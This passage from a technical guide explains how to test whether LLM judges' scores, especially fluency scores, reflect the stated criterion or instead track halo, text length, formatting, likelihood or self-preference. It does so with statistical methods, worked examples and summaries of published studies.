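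*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements psychologists use. Measurements of the same quality should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different qualities (discriminant validity). The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by putting all the correlations in one matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies their method to ergonomic assessments, lists rules for reading the matrix. One is that two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than either method's scores for different traits.

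An invented matrix for a judge and a group of experts might look like this.

| | Experts' fluency | Experts' consistency | Judge's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' consistency | 0.30 | | |
| Judge's fluency | 0.45 | 0.42 | |
| Judge's consistency | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The judge's fluency score shows little sign of measuring fluency in particular. It correlates with the experts' fluency score at 0.45, but almost as strongly with their consistency score, at 0.42. The judge's fluency and consistency scores correlate with each other at 0.85, while the experts' correlate at only 0.30.

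Halo is the tendency of scores on different criteria to move together more than the texts warrant. High correlations between criteria are not enough to show it, so the comparison with the experts is essential. Suppose a text's quality on each criterion is the sum of its overall quality, which has a variance of 3 across the collection, and a part specific to that criterion, which has a variance of 1. A judge that measured everything perfectly would then produce a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 between any two criteria, without any halo.

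Now suppose a second judge has a random bias for or against each text, which shifts all of that text's scores by the same amount and has a variance of 0.5. The correlation between criteria rises only slightly, from 0.75 to 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. The correlation that remains after subtracting overall quality from the scores, called residual halo, is 0 for the perfect judge and 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 for the second judge.

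Sunkavalli measured halo in the Portuguese essay scores with a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. Residual halo is the extent to which the errors in those predictions still move together across the five criteria. The judges' raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Their residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

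Human raters show halo too, so the audit needed a human baseline. The planned comparison used trained raters of two sets of English essays, whose residual halo averaged 0.148, and the judges appeared to be worse. But the judges had scored different essays, in another language and on other criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, and the result reversed:

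| English essays | Judges' residual halo (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In either set, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli treats this as the better estimate but regards the question as open, partly because the second comparison was not preregistered. The human raters' figures also rose from 0.00–0.26 when the model was fitted to people alone to 0.36–0.59 when it included the judges.

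That shift may arise because the model estimates each essay's quality from the scores themselves, and most of those scores came from LLM judges. The model would treat an impression that most judges share as quality rather than halo. It could also treat anything the human raters saw differently in an essay as halo. The reversed comparison may therefore make the judges look better than they are.

The evidence on how to reduce halo is better. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score the Portuguese criteria both all in one request and with a separate request for each. Separate requests lowered the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it for five of the six judges. An evaluator who wants to measure only fluency should therefore not ask for other scores in the same prompt.

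### Overall verdicts and the criteria behind them

Many rubrics ask for scores on several criteria and then an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the verdict follows from the scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares two models' answers. Their judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, all in one response.

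They call their first measure schematic adherence. It predicts each overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

The measure is R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the prediction explains. A second version of the prediction adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complex way, and the higher of the two R² values is used. The scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was about 90% without written reasoning and 70.8% with it.

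A large unexplained share means that the verdict depends on something other than the recorded scores, which could be noise or a quality the rubric doesn't list. But a small unexplained share isn't evidence that the judge applied the criteria, because a judge that based all six scores on a single overall impression would also have perfect schematic adherence.

Feuer and colleagues therefore also measured discriminant validity. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. They also computed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between scores on two different criteria by the typical correlation between scores on the same criterion:

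$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\overline{|r|}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\overline{|r|}_{ii}\,\overline{|r|}_{jj}}}$$

The averages are taken over pairs of questions. A ratio near 1 means the two criteria are practically interchangeable, and Feuer and colleagues use 0.85 as the upper limit for counting them as distinct. Correctness, completeness and style were each consistent across questions but poorly separated from one another. Conciseness was more distinct but had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

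The 0.93 is a raw correlation, so it doesn't show how large the halo effect was. Stronger models' answers may really be more correct, more complete and better written, and the study had no human scores on the same criteria for comparison. The correlation does mean that the five scores provide much less separate information than their names suggest. Scoring each criterion on its own changed the numbers considerably but didn't change the models' ranking.

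### Agreement without the criterion, and the criterion without agreement

Agreement with human ratings can neither prove nor rule out that a judge is using the criterion, and the panels of Rao and Callison-Burch contain examples of both problems. In the HelpSteer2 sample, raters' correctness scores for chatbot replies had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores for overall helpfulness. A judge could therefore agree closely with the correctness scores by scoring helpfulness, without checking any facts. On a panel of long answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels about as often as the judges did.

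The opposite case comes from a panel of conversational replies. Under the criterion, a reply passed if a reader could tell what the speaker meant, even if it was otherwise badly formed. One reply was "i do n't watch it but i do n't really watch it". Two of the three raters marked it as not understandable, perhaps because it is clumsy. All five judges passed it, and GPT-5.6 Luna explained that the speaker clearly says they don't watch the programme. These passes count as five errors in the comparison, although the judges followed the written criterion at least as closely as the raters did.

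## Checking whether measurable text features account for the scores

When agreement statistics don't show what a judge responds to, an evaluator can measure the suspected surface features and test how well they predict the judge's scores. The evaluator runs three regressions on the same texts, using the features to predict the judge's scores, the human ratings, and the difference between the two. Only the third regression shows whether the judge relies on a feature more than the human raters do.

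### From features to a difference in scores

The evaluator should choose the features before looking at any scores, because out of dozens of features, a few will correlate with almost any set of scores by chance. A basic list for fluency would include word count, average sentence length, lexical diversity, a readability grade, punctuation marks per word, and counts of headings, bullet points and bold phrases. It can also include the probability a language model assigns to the text.

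Some of these overlap by construction. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, a common readability formula, combines two simple ratios:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

It therefore partly duplicates average sentence length. Lexical diversity can also overlap with text length. Its simplest measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. A 50-word paragraph with 40 different words has a ratio of 0.80. If the next 50 words add 25 new ones, the ratio for the whole text drops to 0.65, mostly because common words recur. The moving-average version computes the ratio in a window of fixed size, slides the window through the text and averages the results.

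The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed French-language votes in which people chose between two chatbot answers. In their joint model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the plain ratio was associated with 26% lower odds of winning, while the same increase in the moving average was associated with 17% higher odds.

With the features computed, the evaluator fits a model that predicts the judge's score s from them on some of the texts, then tests it on the others. The usual measure of success is

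$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (s-\hat{s})^2}{\sum (s-\bar{s})^2}$$

where ŝ is the predicted score and s̄ the average score. Testing on new texts matters because a model with many features can fit the quirks of the texts it has seen. Related texts should stay on the same side of the split. In SummEval, for example, the 16 summaries of one article belong together.

A valid fluency judge's scores should be partly predictable from the number of agreement errors, so a high R² is not a fault in itself. Repeating the regression with the human ratings shows how predictable those are, but comparing the two R² values is not enough. If the raters are inconsistent, their ratings will have a low R² whatever features they respond to. A judge that rewarded long sentences as strongly as the raters penalised them could also have the same R² as the raters.

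The difference regression compares the judge and the raters text by text. For judge score J, human rating H and features x₁ to x_k, it is

$$J_i - H_i = a + b_1 x_{i1} + \dots + b_k x_{ik} + e_i$$

Suppose texts that are one standard deviation longer get 0.3 more points from the raters and 0.5 more from the judge. The coefficient on length is then 0.2, the difference between the two. If they get 0.3 more points from both, the coefficient is zero, no matter how well length predicts each set of scores. If the judge is equally harsh on every text, only the constant a changes.

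### Student assignments marked by people and models

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) predicted both human and machine marks for 608 psychology assignments from three British universities. The machine marks came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers computed 33 features, condensed them into six composites, and added the university as a predictor. Together, the composites and the university explained 38.5% of the variance in the weighted average of the three models' marks, 32.0% to 36.5% for each model alone, and 11.1% for the human marks.

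Noise in the human marks accounts for some of that gap. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which correlations between two markers on compulsory UK psychology units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Even at 0.47, the features would explain only about 24% (0.111/0.47) of the variation in human marks that a second marker would reproduce. This is still below the figure for any of the models, whose marks barely changed when they marked the same work again.

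Because both regressions use the same predictors on the same texts, subtracting their coefficients gives the coefficients of the difference regression. Three composites reliably predicted at least one set of marks:

| Composite | Human marks | Models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Lexical richness | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

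The models' marks rose with the sentence-complexity composite, while the human marks did not. The two coefficients differ by 0.33. Their standard errors are 0.17 and 0.08, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.19 if the errors were unrelated. This is good reason to suspect that the models' marks depend more on sentence complexity than the human marks do, but 0.33 is not a precise estimate of the difference.

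*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) examined models trained to score French essays and found that the models' scores tracked linguistic features only slightly more closely than human raters' scores did.

### Holding the human rating fixed

For a single feature, an evaluator can do much the same check with three correlations. In the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (November 2026) simulated scores for 120 short requests by English learners. Length correlated with the LLM judges' scores at 0.56 and with the human ratings at 0.38. Suppose the judges' scores and the human ratings correlate at 0.70, a figure invented for this example.

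A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together once a third is held fixed. For judge J, human rating H and length L,

$$r_{JH\cdot L} = \frac{r_{JH} - r_{JL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{JL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.56 \times 0.38}{\sqrt{(1-0.56^2)(1-0.38^2)}} \approx 0.64$$

Agreement between judge and raters hardly falls when length is held fixed, so a shared taste for long texts explains little of it. Swapping the roles of length and the human rating gives

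$$r_{JL\cdot H} = \frac{0.56 - 0.70 \times 0.38}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.38^2)}} \approx 0.45$$

Among texts that the raters scored equally, the judge still tends to give the longer ones more. It tracks quality and also over-rewards length.

In Kishore's simulation, the correlation between judge and human scores is actually 0.88. Using that value in the second formula raises the judge's link to length from 0.45 to 0.51, so closer agreement does not imply less over-reliance. Kishore had built the length effect into the data, and the difference regression detected it, but the standard agreement statistics did not. Each extra standard deviation of length, about ten words, added 0.23 points to the judges' scores relative to the raters', on a scale from 0 to 5.

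The link between length and score can also disappear with real judges. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine LLM judges score 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and conciseness. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, as they would if they were biased toward length. This association effectively vanished once the regression included ratings from trained human annotators, who had also scored the longer answers higher.

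### Noisy raters and unequal scales

Holding the human rating fixed does not fully hold quality fixed, because ratings contain noise. In Kishore's simulation, a single rater has a reliability of 0.69, meaning that 69% of the variance in that rater's scores reflects real differences between the texts. A perfect judge's scores would equal the texts' true quality. If the rater's scores correlate with length at 0.38, the perfect judge's scores correlate with length at 0.46, because they lack the rater's noise, and with the rater's scores at 0.83. The partial correlation between judge and length is then 0.28, so the judge appears to over-reward length even though its scores are perfect. Averaging three raters raises reliability to 0.87 and reduces this partial correlation to 0.18.

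The difference regression largely avoids this problem, since random noise in the ratings doesn't tend to rise or fall with length. But the regression assumes that the judge's and the raters' scores are equally spread out. Kishore warns that if the judge's scores are more spread out, the difference will correlate with anything related to quality. A judge whose scores are less spread out causes the opposite error. It scores good texts too low and poor ones too high, so if good texts tend to be long, it appears to undervalue length.

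The models' narrower spread of marks may explain why their coefficient on length in the student assignments was 0.14 lower than the human one (0.84 against 0.98). The standard deviation of each model's marks was 46% to 83% of that of the human marks, depending on the university. To match the human spread, Corsi and colleagues had to stretch the models' average marks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Even a factor of 1.4 would raise the models' coefficient to about 1.2, above the human one.

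Kishore suggests adding the human average as a predictor in the difference regression. This corrects for unequal spread between the judge's scores and the human ratings, but it gives the same feature coefficients as predicting the judge's score from the features and the human average, so noisy ratings become a problem again. Evaluators should run the regression with and without the human average, and collect several ratings per text. If a feature matters in only one version, its coefficient there may come from noise or from the difference in scales.

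### Labels that a surface predictor can reproduce

Surface features may also predict the human labels themselves. If they predict them well, a judge's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that it applied the criterion. Chen and colleagues measure how much room a label set leaves for better evidence, and call this its validation power:

$$VP = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

a_human is how well people agree with the labels, and a_surface is how well the best of a fixed set of predictors agrees with them without access to the criterion. Both are corrected for chance. One predictor uses only length, another uses character sequences, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words, and a third is designed to infer how each text was produced.

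The audit covered public datasets that researchers use to validate LLM judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers with one in each pair marked as better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Labels reproduced without the criterion |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
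| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

Suppose a new group of people matched 80% of the MT-Bench votes (an invented figure). Their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the surface predictor, so the validation power would be 0.25. A judge that matched 70% of the votes would be less than three percentage points ahead of the surface predictor, which ignores what the answers mean, even though 70% looks respectable.

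The MT-Bench result is surprising because people read those answers before voting on them. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the voters' preferences depended heavily on surface form or whether the better answers also differed in surface form.

RewardBench shows how a control for length can fail. Its designers required preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones, to stop models from scoring well by favouring long answers. But Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs in the released data, so the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it. RM-Bench did better by including every answer in three styles, so that style doesn't vary with correctness.

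The surface predictor has to be given texts in the same format as the judge, either singly or in pairs. A rule for single texts can use only absolute properties, such as having more than 200 words, while a rule for pairs can also use relative ones, such as being the shorter. On RM-Bench, chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 for single answers and 0.10 for pairs, but on MT-Bench it was 0.30 and 0.35. Predictors also transferred poorly between datasets. In the only two cases where a predictor trained on one set could be scored on another, agreement was 0.16 and 0.11, so an evaluator can't rely on a surface predictor trained on someone else's data.

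None of these sets isolates fluency, so anyone evaluating a fluency judge would have to repeat the audit on fluency ratings. On SummEval, Haldar and colleagues found that predictors trained on language models' internal activations agreed with the experts more closely than a predictor based on 13 surface features did.

### Judges that outperform readability formulas

If a judge relied on one familiar feature, that feature alone should do about as well as the judge. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared simple counts, readability formulas and an LLM judge (Llama-3.3-70B with three different prompts) on five sets of English texts with known difficulty levels. The table gives absolute rank correlations (Kendall's tau) with those levels, because some measures score difficulty and others ease.

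| Texts | LLM judge, three prompts | Best count or formula | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.56–0.61 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.50–0.59 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Explanations curated by people | 0.68–0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| School science explanations | 0.52–0.61 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

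On four of the five sets, the judge beat every traditional measure whichever of the three prompts it used, even though the best traditional measure differed from set to set. Length can't explain this, since word counts were weak predictors on those four sets. On the fifth set, which contains explanations that GPT-4 wrote, how difficult people found a text was linked to its length, and counting words worked nearly as well as the judge.

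Belem and colleagues classified the reasons human annotators gave for 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Difficult or simple wording was the most common, but annotators also mentioned analogies a small child could follow and topics that belong to a university course. A formula based on syllables and sentence length can't detect such analogies or topics.

This is good evidence that LLM judges aren't just applying readability formulas. It's weaker evidence against reliance on surface features in general, because Belem and colleagues tested each measure separately without fitting a combination of them. One prompt also led the judge to penalise texts that contained numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville". Readability also differs from fluency. For example, a well-formed sentence about endergonic reactions is fluent but hard to read.

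### Modelling the gap between judge and raters

Ordinary regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how raters use a scale. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a framework called Bridge that assumes only that the ratings are in order. It supposes that people's opinion of a text is a hidden score Z_h, and that the judge's hidden score is

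$$Z_l = \beta Z_h + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_k x_k$$

Here β is how strongly the judge follows human opinion, and each γ is the extra credit or penalty the judge gives for a feature. The method computes Z_l from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating. It then predicts the human ratings from Z_l and the features, and tests whether each γ differs from zero.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this method to six judges, starting from 47 features. On two data sets, one of rated answers and one of votes between pairs of answers, the coefficient on length was negative for every judge, which means the judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. On the paired answers, they also gave more credit than people did for bold text. Some of the 47 features, including fluency and creativity, were scores from an LLM, so their coefficients partly compare one model's scores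 with another's.

The length result needs some caution because the equation doesn't account for random error in the judge's score. If longer answers tend to be better and the judge measures quality imprecisely, length will help predict the human ratings even when the judge has no length bias. The judge would then appear to undervalue length. The worked example above shows how much the direction of prediction matters. With the human rating held fixed, the judge's scores correlated with length at 0.45. With the judge's score held fixed, the human ratings correlated with length at −0.02, so an evaluator who used only the second calculation would see almost no sign that the judge over-relies on length.

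These methods can test only features that someone thought to measure. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, instead derive the features from the judge's own comparisons. The judge compares many pairs of texts, names the features on which they differ, and states which text is stronger on each. Another LLM call groups the different wordings into shared features. A statistical model then estimates a score for every text on every feature. When the judge cites a feature, the probability that it favours the text shown first is

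$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+\beta)}}$$

where Δ is the difference between the two texts' scores on that feature and β is the judge's bias towards the first position (a different quantity from the β in Bridge). The model also uses silence as evidence, since a judge is less likely to mention a feature on which two texts barely differ.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with planted features, such as years of experience and known programming languages, and it recovered all 16 target features. In an audit of fluency scores, the method could show that a judge repeatedly cites vocabulary or tone, but it can't detect reliance on features the judge never mentions, which could well include length.

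Text features can also help predict where a judge's ratings are unstable, whether it scores too high or too low. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models rate the summaries in SummEval and adjusted for each model's strictness. They then looked for ratings that were unstable among the models but not among people. Word counts, compression, the numbers of digits and negations, and the texts' vocabulary together partly predicted these cases. The cases were concentrated in factual consistency, where 75% of ratings were unstable among the models and 51% among people. For fluency, both figures were 49%, though the unstable ratings were not necessarily for the same summaries.

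### Overlapping features, useful length and causes

Features that usually appear together are hard to separate, even with a lot of data. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested headings alone in the more than 137,000 French votes, an increase of one standard deviation in headings was associated with 22% higher odds of winning. When they also included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks, the figure fell to 9%. The figure for lists fell from 17% to 7%. An evaluator with a few hundred summaries is unlikely to be able to tell how much each feature contributes, and would do better to treat formatting as one group and report how well it predicts the scores.

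Adjusting scores to remove a feature's effect can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be more complete, and learners who write fluently may write more in the time allowed. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted a ranking of 116 chatbots for length, formatting and language, which moved 36 of them by at least ten places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better, and the researchers recommend publishing both rankings. For a fluency judge, checking how the features relate to human ratings is a better guide than automatically adjusting for length.

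A clear coefficient in the difference regression shows only an association. In a collection such as SummEval, one system may write long summaries that also contain awkward phrases, which the raters notice and the judge misses. The judge would then appear to over-reward length even if it didn't respond to length. A coefficient of zero doesn't rule out an effect of length either, because a judge that favours medium-length texts over both short and long ones can have no linear relationship with length.

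Testing whether length itself affects the score requires changing the length while keeping the rest of the text as constant as possible. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this for judges that rate a passage's relevance to a search query, and found that length affected their scores even when the meaning stayed the same.

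## Checking whether the score follows how probable the text is

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a fluency score follows likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to a text. A scrambled sentence exposed the imaginary judge that counted spelling errors. It would not expose a judge that followed likelihood, because scrambling makes a sentence far less probable, so this judge would give it a low score. Agreement errors, missing words and misspellings also lower likelihood. A judge that followed likelihood could therefore rank texts much as people do, and mark down most of the faults in SummEval's definition, without applying the definition.

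LLM judges also have this information to hand, since they began as models trained to predict text. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its N tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\log P(\text{text}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Perplexity turns this sum into an average per token, and lower values mean more predictable text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\log P(\text{text})}$$

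If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the text has a probability of 0.01 and a perplexity of 4.6. The score is calculated only from the probabilities the model gives the digits "1" to "5", so an evaluator has to measure whether it is related to the text's probability.

### Why fluent sentences can be improbable

"Seldom had she seen so gaunt a heron" is a good sentence that few models would predict. "Please do not hesitate to contact us should you have any queries" is stilted and highly predictable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases by separating the message someone wants to express from any errors made in expressing it. Under their assumptions, a sentence with d grammatical errors has a probability of roughly

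$$P(s) \approx P(m)\,(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right)^{d}$$

where P(m) is the probability of the message, ε is the small chance of an error, and K is the number of different errors possible at each step. Each error makes the sentence less probable, but so does an unusual message.

Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and people write about an unnamed man going to the store 10,000 times more often than about Cordelia going there. Then "He went to the store herself" is ten times as probable as "Cordelia went to the store herself", although only the second is grammatical. This also happens in real models. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

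Researchers therefore test models on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and express nearly the same message, so that P(m) largely cancels. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B on English pairs, and the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of them. Likelihood did worse when they pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing. Even with the best of several corrections, a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscored a randomly drawn ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The corrections included averaging over tokens and subtracting each token's log-frequency so that rare words lower the score less.

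A judge that separated the same pooled sentences much better than this could not be relying on those likelihoods alone. News summaries are a harder case because they share a subject and a style, and differences in likelihood may come more from errors than from what the summaries say.

### Likelihood bias and how to measure it

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) tested whether the judge rewards likely text more than people do, using the idea behind the difference regression. They computed each text's log-likelihood given the task and the input. They rescaled the judge's scores and the human ratings to the same mean and range, then subtracted the human rating from the judge's score for each text. Their BiasScore is the Spearman rank correlation between the log-likelihoods and these differences. A BiasScore of 1 means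 that the judge overrates texts more as their likelihood increases, and 0 means no such tendency.

The table has invented scores for five sentences from a larger collection.

| Likelihood rank (1 = least likely) | Judge | People | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 5 |

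The two sets of ranks differ by one place for two of the sentences, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and

$$\text{BiasScore} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.9$$

The BiasScore measures how consistent the bias is, not how many points it changes scores by, so dividing all the differences by 100 would leave it at 0.9. It can also reflect text length, because Ohi and colleagues add up the log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, which nearly always gives longer texts lower likelihoods. A judge that marked long texts more harshly than people did would get a positive BiasScore even if it ignored how predictable they were. Using the average log-probability per token, or adding length as a second feature in a difference regression, would help separate the effects of length and predictability.

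Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both long superseded, on two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns structured facts into English sentences, and in grammar correction, it rewrites a faulty sentence. OpenAI's interface did not supply likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead.

| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5 BiasScore | Llama 2 13B BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
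| Data-to-text | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Data-to-text | Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Data-to-text | Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Data-to-text | Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Data-to-text | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Grammar correction | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction | Fluency | 0.36 | 0.16 |

In data-to-text, the bias was weaker for fluency than for relevance or data coverage. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood does less harm when a criterion concerns the text alone, because likelihood is closely related to such criteria. This is reasonable, but not all the results support it. GPT-3.5's highest BiasScore was for grammar, which also concerns the text alone.

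Nor does a lower BiasScore for fluency mean that the judge was applying the definition of fluency. Consider a judge that reports likelihood and nothing else, whatever the criterion. If its scores and the human ratings are equally spread out, and the human ratings correlate with likelihood at r, then the correlation between likelihood and the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

For a judge that scores only by likelihood, the measured bias is 0.71 on a criterion where people's ratings are unrelated to likelihood (r = 0) and 0.32 on one where they correlate with it at 0.8. Such a judge would therefore look much less biased on fluency than on relevance, because likelihood is a better guide to fluency.

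### Correcting the judge with biased examples

Ohi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They looked for very likely texts that the judge had overrated and very unlikely texts that it had underrated. They put the eight most extreme cases in the prompt as examples, with the human ratings in place of the judge's scores. The original prompt had also contained eight rated examples, chosen at random, so only the choice of examples changed.

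The correction worked well for Llama 2 on data-to-text fluency. The model's BiasScore fell from 0.20 to 0.00, and its rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.33 to 0.52. One test sentence, "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", was a garbled statement about a company called MotorSport Vision. It was among the least likely in the set, ranking 541st of 568. People gave it 85 out of 100, and the correction raised the judge's score from 2.46 to 4.32 out of 5. That is closer to the human rating, though a strict editor might have preferred the original score.

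GPT-3.5's BiasScore on the same criterion rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, even though its agreement with people improved from 0.41 to 0.55. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that a correction has removed likelihood bias. GPT-3.5 may instead have learned from the extreme examples how the raters used the scale. In grammar correction, Llama 2's BiasScore for grammar stayed at 0.24.

### Perplexity in place of a judge

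An evaluator can also use likelihood as a surface predictor and check whether it agrees with human ratings as closely as the judge does. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) did this on eight data sets in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They scored each text by its perplexity alone, and also prompted models for scores, using three prompts of increasing detail. On criteria they call content-based, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

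The group is broader than its name suggests, and the result varies greatly within it.

| Criterion | Perplexity | Prompted scores, across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.49–0.93 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Metacognition | 0.37 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33–0.44 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45–0.47 |

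The perfect correlation for harmlessness probably means that very few texts had a rating for it. The fluency row, which uses SummEval's expert ratings, is more informative. Perplexity correlated better with those ratings than the prompted scores did, although it involves no definition of fluency. A correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings is therefore not evidence that a judge understood the definition. But the judges cannot simply have been reporting perplexity, or their scores would have correlated about as well as perplexity did. Prompting was clearly better than perplexity on naturalness, so the prompted scores must have reflected something that perplexity does not measure.

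The results behind these averages also differ between models. Across all criteria, perplexity did better than the most detailed prompt for Mistral (0.32 against 0.31) and Prometheus-2 (0.33 against 0.27), but worse for Llama 3 70B (0.30 against 0.37). Murugadoss and colleagues could not compute perplexity for GPT-4 Turbo, but its prompted scores reached 0.47, well above the perplexity result for any other model.

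### Evidence from stronger judges

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 rated the SummEval summaries, and an older OpenAI model supplied their perplexities. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 3 for fluency had an average perplexity of 7.92, compared with 6.01 for those it gave a 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.96 and 6.39 respectively. GPT-4's fluency ratings thus appear to follow perplexity more closely than the experts' do.

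A difference in strictness could produce part of that gap. The experts gave most summaries a 5, so the average perplexity of those summaries is necessarily close to the average for the whole set. A stricter judge would give 5s to only the best of them, so its 5s would have lower average perplexity even if it ranked the summaries exactly as the experts did.

GPT-4 also tended to give summaries higher fluency ratings when the *source article* had low perplexity, and this result is harder to dismiss. The articles' average perplexity was 8.48 when GPT-4 gave the summary a 3 and 7.06 when it gave a 5. The experts' ratings showed no such trend. GPT-4's prompt included the article, so this result is a good reason to leave the article out of a fluency prompt, as Haldar and colleagues did.

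Likelihood may also help explain why judges often favour their own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) sorted pairs of chatbot answers by the difference in their perplexities. For most of the open models they tested, including Llama 3.1, the judge's choices shifted towards the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people's did. The shift was usually about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text.

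How probable the text is may not fully explain the scores current models give. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests, which a computer can check. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Familiar wording could contribute, but a model could also misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing the code and when checking it.

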